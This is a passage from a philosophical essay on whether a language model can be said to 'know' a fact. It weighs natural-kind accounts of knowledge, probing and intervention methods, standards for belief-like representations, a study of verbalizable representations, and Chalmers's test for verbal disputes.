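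If "knows" were like "jade", some people would know a fact by being in one state and others by being in a different state. Either state would be enough, so A would know who designed the lighthouse if it had one of them. But it seems more likely that any separate states occur together in nearly every adult. If A had only one of them, its case would be closer to "mass" before Einstein than to "jade", and discovering this wouldn't settle whether A knows who designed the lighthouse.

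Samples also don't determine which underlying nature matters. A gold ring is a sample of gold, of metal and of matter. A pupil who knows her times tables is in a certain state of a human brain. She also has reliable information that guides what she does, a state she may share with many animals, and perhaps she is in a state shared by any system that stores and uses information. If "knows" refers to the brain state, A knows nothing. If it refers to storing and using information, we have to ask how much use is enough, and we return to the four tests in A's table.

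### Kornblith on knowledge in animals

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that knowledge is a natural kind and that scientists who study animal behaviour already rely on this kind in their explanations. A plover can lead a fox away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, but only if it keeps track of where the fox is. The bird's belief about the fox explains what it does, and the truth of that belief explains why the trick works. Kornblith thinks that to explain why plovers in general have this ability, and have kept it over many generations, we must add that they form such beliefs by reliable processes. He concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

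A critic can object that a plover that found the fox by a lucky guess would save its eggs just as well. Scientists need to cite true beliefs to explain one bird's success and reliable processes to explain the species' success, but they may never need a single category that combines the two. Kornblith can answer that natural selection preserves the combination, because plovers wouldn't keep guessing correctly for generations.

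Even if Kornblith is right, his account is hard to apply to A. Whether A's belief comes from a reliable process depends on how we describe the process. "Answering direct questions about the lighthouse" is 98% reliable, while "answering questions about who designed the lighthouse, however they are worded" is about 68% reliable on an equal mix of the four tests. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and theories like Kornblith's faced it long before language models existed. Kornblith also follows the philosopher Richard Boyd in treating a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Boyd accepted that a thing can have some properties of a cluster and lack others, and that science may then be unable to settle whether it belongs to the kind. So even if knowledge is a natural kind, A could be a borderline case.

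### Probes and interventions

To find out what state A is in, researchers have to look inside it. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe, the kind of simple classifier that found letter counts in small models, can use these numbers to predict whether the sentence that produced them is true. A common kind calculates

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

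where h is the list of activations, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit sentences that they have already labelled as true or false.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall testing probes that Azaria and Mitchell had developed to tell when a model takes a sentence to be true. The original sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

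Since a probe may also pick up information that the model never uses, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner explain how this can also diagnose a mistake. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are", and a probe for grammatical number indicates that it has represented the subject as plural. Researchers can shift the activations towards the singular without changing anything else. If the model then writes "is", it probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject wrongly. If the probe had indicated "singular" all along, the mistake must have arisen at a later step.

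The same methods could explain A's failures on the reversed question. A may have no stored link from Winstanley to the lighthouse, or it may have one that the question seldom activates. Or it may activate the right answer and then suppress it, as the small models that miscounted letters seemed to do. Each of these problems would need a different repair, so an engineer would have good reason to find out which explanation is correct.

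### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a model's internal representation of truth should meet to count as belief-like. They take a model to have such a representation if it somehow marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and these marks influence what it writes.

| Standard | What it requires | How A could violate it |
|---|---|---|
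| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs | It marks many well-known facts about buildings as false |
| Coherence | The marks are consistent, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded | It marks "Winstanley designed the lighthouse" as true and "The lighthouse was designed by Winstanley" as false |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the marks works for different subjects | It marks truths about buildings in one way and truths about people in another |
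| Use | The marks help to determine what the model writes | It marks the sentence about Winstanley as true but writes as if it were false |

The dissociation in A's table may be closer to a failure of use than to a failure of coherence. It resembles incoherence because the direct and reversed questions concern a single fact, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model should give the same mark to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". But A can't mark a question as true or false. If we give A the whole sentence in either order, the prompt contains both names, and A may well mark both versions as true. Its marks would then be coherent, but it would still be unable to produce the lighthouse when given only the man. A model that writes a slant rhyme and later denies that it is one is more plausibly incoherent.

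Neither kind of failure would settle whether A has the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a representation meets their standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like, but they set no minimum. They include uniformity partly for our convenience, because marks that we had to look for in a new place each time would be of little use to us. If a model kept track of the truth in a piecemeal way, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Their standards are a good guide for building a belief detector, but they don't establish how much coherence or use the ordinary word "belief" requires.

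Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add a requirement that no probe could check. They point out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They argue that a state that carries information is a belief only if it is defective when false. If you aren't a head chef, believing that you are is defective, but imagining it isn't. Training on text alone adjusts a model's states to predict that text, and a false picture of the world that predicted it well would not be defective. So a base model may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. If developers then reward the model for truthful answers, its states can acquire truth as a goal and become beliefs.

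On this view, a full explanation of a model has to include its history. That history could settle whether a base model has any beliefs, if we accept the principle about defective states. It doesn't help much with A, because A is a chat assistant, and any training in truthfulness it received affected its direct and reversed answers alike.

### Whether looking inside is enough

People sometimes act on a claim without believing it. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent and plan her case around it, yet have no idea whether he is. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes couldn't distinguish such acceptance from belief. Both states influence what someone says, have to be fairly coherent, and can concern any subject. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief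 responds to evidence and stays the same across settings. To tell them apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the system does.

Friedman and Duede therefore think that internal methods are too fragile to identify mental states unless researchers ground them in behaviour across many contexts. They draw on an example from a neuroscience article by John Krakauer and four colleagues. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other, and researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. Scientists did not realise that signals from prey affect just a small part of the body until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied similarly localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

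This is a good argument against relying on probes alone. However, researchers can run a probe while they vary the stakes, and Friedman and Duede don't want to abandon internal methods. A's table also already records behaviour across contexts. Further contexts would add rows to the table, and they could show that A merely accepts that Winstanley designed the lighthouse, for example if it named someone else whenever a wrong answer would have serious consequences. If they didn't show this, A's ability profile would be longer, but the question about the word would remain.

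Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that finding a mechanism inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. She talks without using it, putting sentences together from remembered phrases and shortcuts. The module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. Someone examining her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts, but Cappelen and Dever think she is following the rules. The corrections could even come from a linguist standing next to her. So a model may have reasoned logically even if researchers look for a step of logic inside it and don't find one.

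Cappelen and Dever argue that such a finding isn't sufficient, using the example of a network that identifies animals. Researchers work out which image most strongly activates one part of the network. The image looks to them like a dog's snout, so they conclude that this part detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers themselves called it a snout. Cappelen and Dever add that if neurons forming the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

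The Argentina example is convincing because only a resemblance connects the pattern with Argentina. Millière and Buckner's account of representation, which they don't present as a reply to Cappelen and Dever, requires more. The state must carry information about a thing, the system must use that information, and training or evolution must have selected the state for this job. Researchers can test the first two requirements by experiment. They changed the activations that seemed to represent one square of the board in Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it is hard to maintain that only the researchers connected those activations with the square.

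Cappelen and Dever could accept this, since they allow that findings about mechanisms, combined with philosophical argument, might support conclusions about what a model represents. Their point about the grammar module is harder to answer, and it applies to A. If engineers found no stored link from Winstanley to the lighthouse, that would explain the 30%. But to conclude that A doesn't know who designed the lighthouse, they would also need to show that knowing this requires such a link, which they couldn't do by examining the weights.

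### Information that many processes can use

If some internal state did explain why several abilities go together, it would be the best candidate for what "knows" refers to. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported something of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations of concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer they calculated

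J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

over a thousand texts. J measures how a small change in the activations at that layer typically affects the activations at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. From J they derived a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary, such that moving along it makes the model more disposed to produce that token at some point. They call the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe the J-space. It never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

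They could then replace one concept with another and leave the rest unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this one, replacing the concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

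In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and then did various tasks, with and without an exchange of "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal result | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
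| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for all eight passages tested. The model could evidently use one representation to report the language and answer questions that depended on it, while using something else to continue the text. In another experiment, models broke lines of text at the right width with no sign of the character count in the J-space, but the count appeared there when a question required it.

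The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure incompletely. They also tested whether the same exchange would change the model's answers to different questions. For example, replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent. The exchange carried over in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. So the evidence that many processes share a representation is good for some concepts and weak for others.

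If the results hold up, they could explain part of A's profile. Gurnee and colleagues include recall of a single fact among the tasks that don't need the J-space, whereas questions with a hidden step usually need it. A may therefore name Winstanley almost automatically when someone asks who designed the lighthouse. To say which county the designer came from, it has to make "Winstanley" available to another process without writing it down, and perhaps it manages this only about half the time.

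They would also give us a difference that researchers discovered rather than stipulated, between information that a model can put to many uses and information that serves only one. If we proposed that "knows" has always referred to the first kind, we would have to account for things people know but aren't thinking about, since the J-space contains only what is active at a given moment. Chalmers notes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep, and suggests that in a neural network such a belief would be in the weights. We would then have to say that a model knows a fact if the fact becomes available whenever it is needed, and A's fact becomes available on only some of those occasions.

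The Spanish passage raises a similar difficulty. After the exchange, the model says that the passage is in French but continues it in fluent Spanish. Its answers are evidence that it doesn't know the passage is in Spanish, and its continuation is evidence that it does. We know a good deal about why it behaves like this, because the researchers caused it, but we can't tell from that whether it knows.

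### Banning the word

Chalmers proposed a test for such disagreements in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). Both sides stop using the disputed word, and we see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they don't, the dispute was only about the word.

Suppose two engineers, Ines and Rob, have a complete account of A's mechanisms. They agree that A has a strong link from the lighthouse to Winstanley and a weak one back. Ines says A knows who designed the lighthouse, and Rob says it doesn't. A colleague forbids them to say "know", as well as "believe", "grasp" and "really", since they could use those words to restate the same argument.

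Ines says that A gives the right name when anyone asks who designed the lighthouse. Rob agrees, but says that it usually can't name the lighthouse when someone asks what Winstanley designed. Ines has never denied that, and adds that A can pick the lighthouse out of a list. Rob accepts this too, but says that A would give up its answer as soon as a user insisted that the designer was John Smeaton, who built a later lighthouse on the same rocks. Ines thinks it would stick to Winstanley. Now they really do disagree about A. They could work out the answer from the mechanisms, but it is quicker to test A. It sticks to Winstanley in 93 conversations out of 100, and Rob admits that he was wrong.

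The colleague asks if they still disagree about anything. Rob begins, "Yes, it still doesn't...", but can't finish the sentence without a forbidden word. By Chalmers's test, their remaining dispute is verbal.

Rob might have been able to finish his sentence in one of three ways. If he had said that A has no conscious experience of being sure, he and Ines could have gone on arguing, and their argument would have been about A. If he had said that A lacks the state which explains how people manage all four tasks, he would have raised a question about human psychology that a discovery like the chemists' might answer. They would then both have a reason to use "know" in line with the answer. He might also have said that a museum shouldn't tell its visitors that A knows about the lighthouse, because they would expect too much of A. That is a practical matter, and Ines might well agree.

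A verbal dispute can still have a right answer. If Rob said that a triangle has four sides because he used "triangle" for squares, the dispute would be verbal, but he would be wrong about English. To conclude that neither he nor Ines is wrong about "know", we must also establish that past use of the word doesn't decide A's case. Chalmers's test can't establish that, but it shows that examining A further won't help.

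Someone who agrees with Timothy Williamson that knowledge is a basic state could object to the ban. On this view, Rob can't finish his sentence because no other words express what he means. Chalmers allows that some concepts may be too basic for us to restate a disagreement about them in other terms. "Ought" is a plausible example. Two people can agree on every other fact about a promise and still disagree about whether to keep it, so one will keep it and the other won't. Ines and Rob, by contrast, now expect the same answers from A and would use it for the same jobs. A defender of Williamson's view might reply that knowledge matters because we are entitled to rely on someone who knows, but Ines and Rob already agree on which questions a visitor can rely on A to answer.
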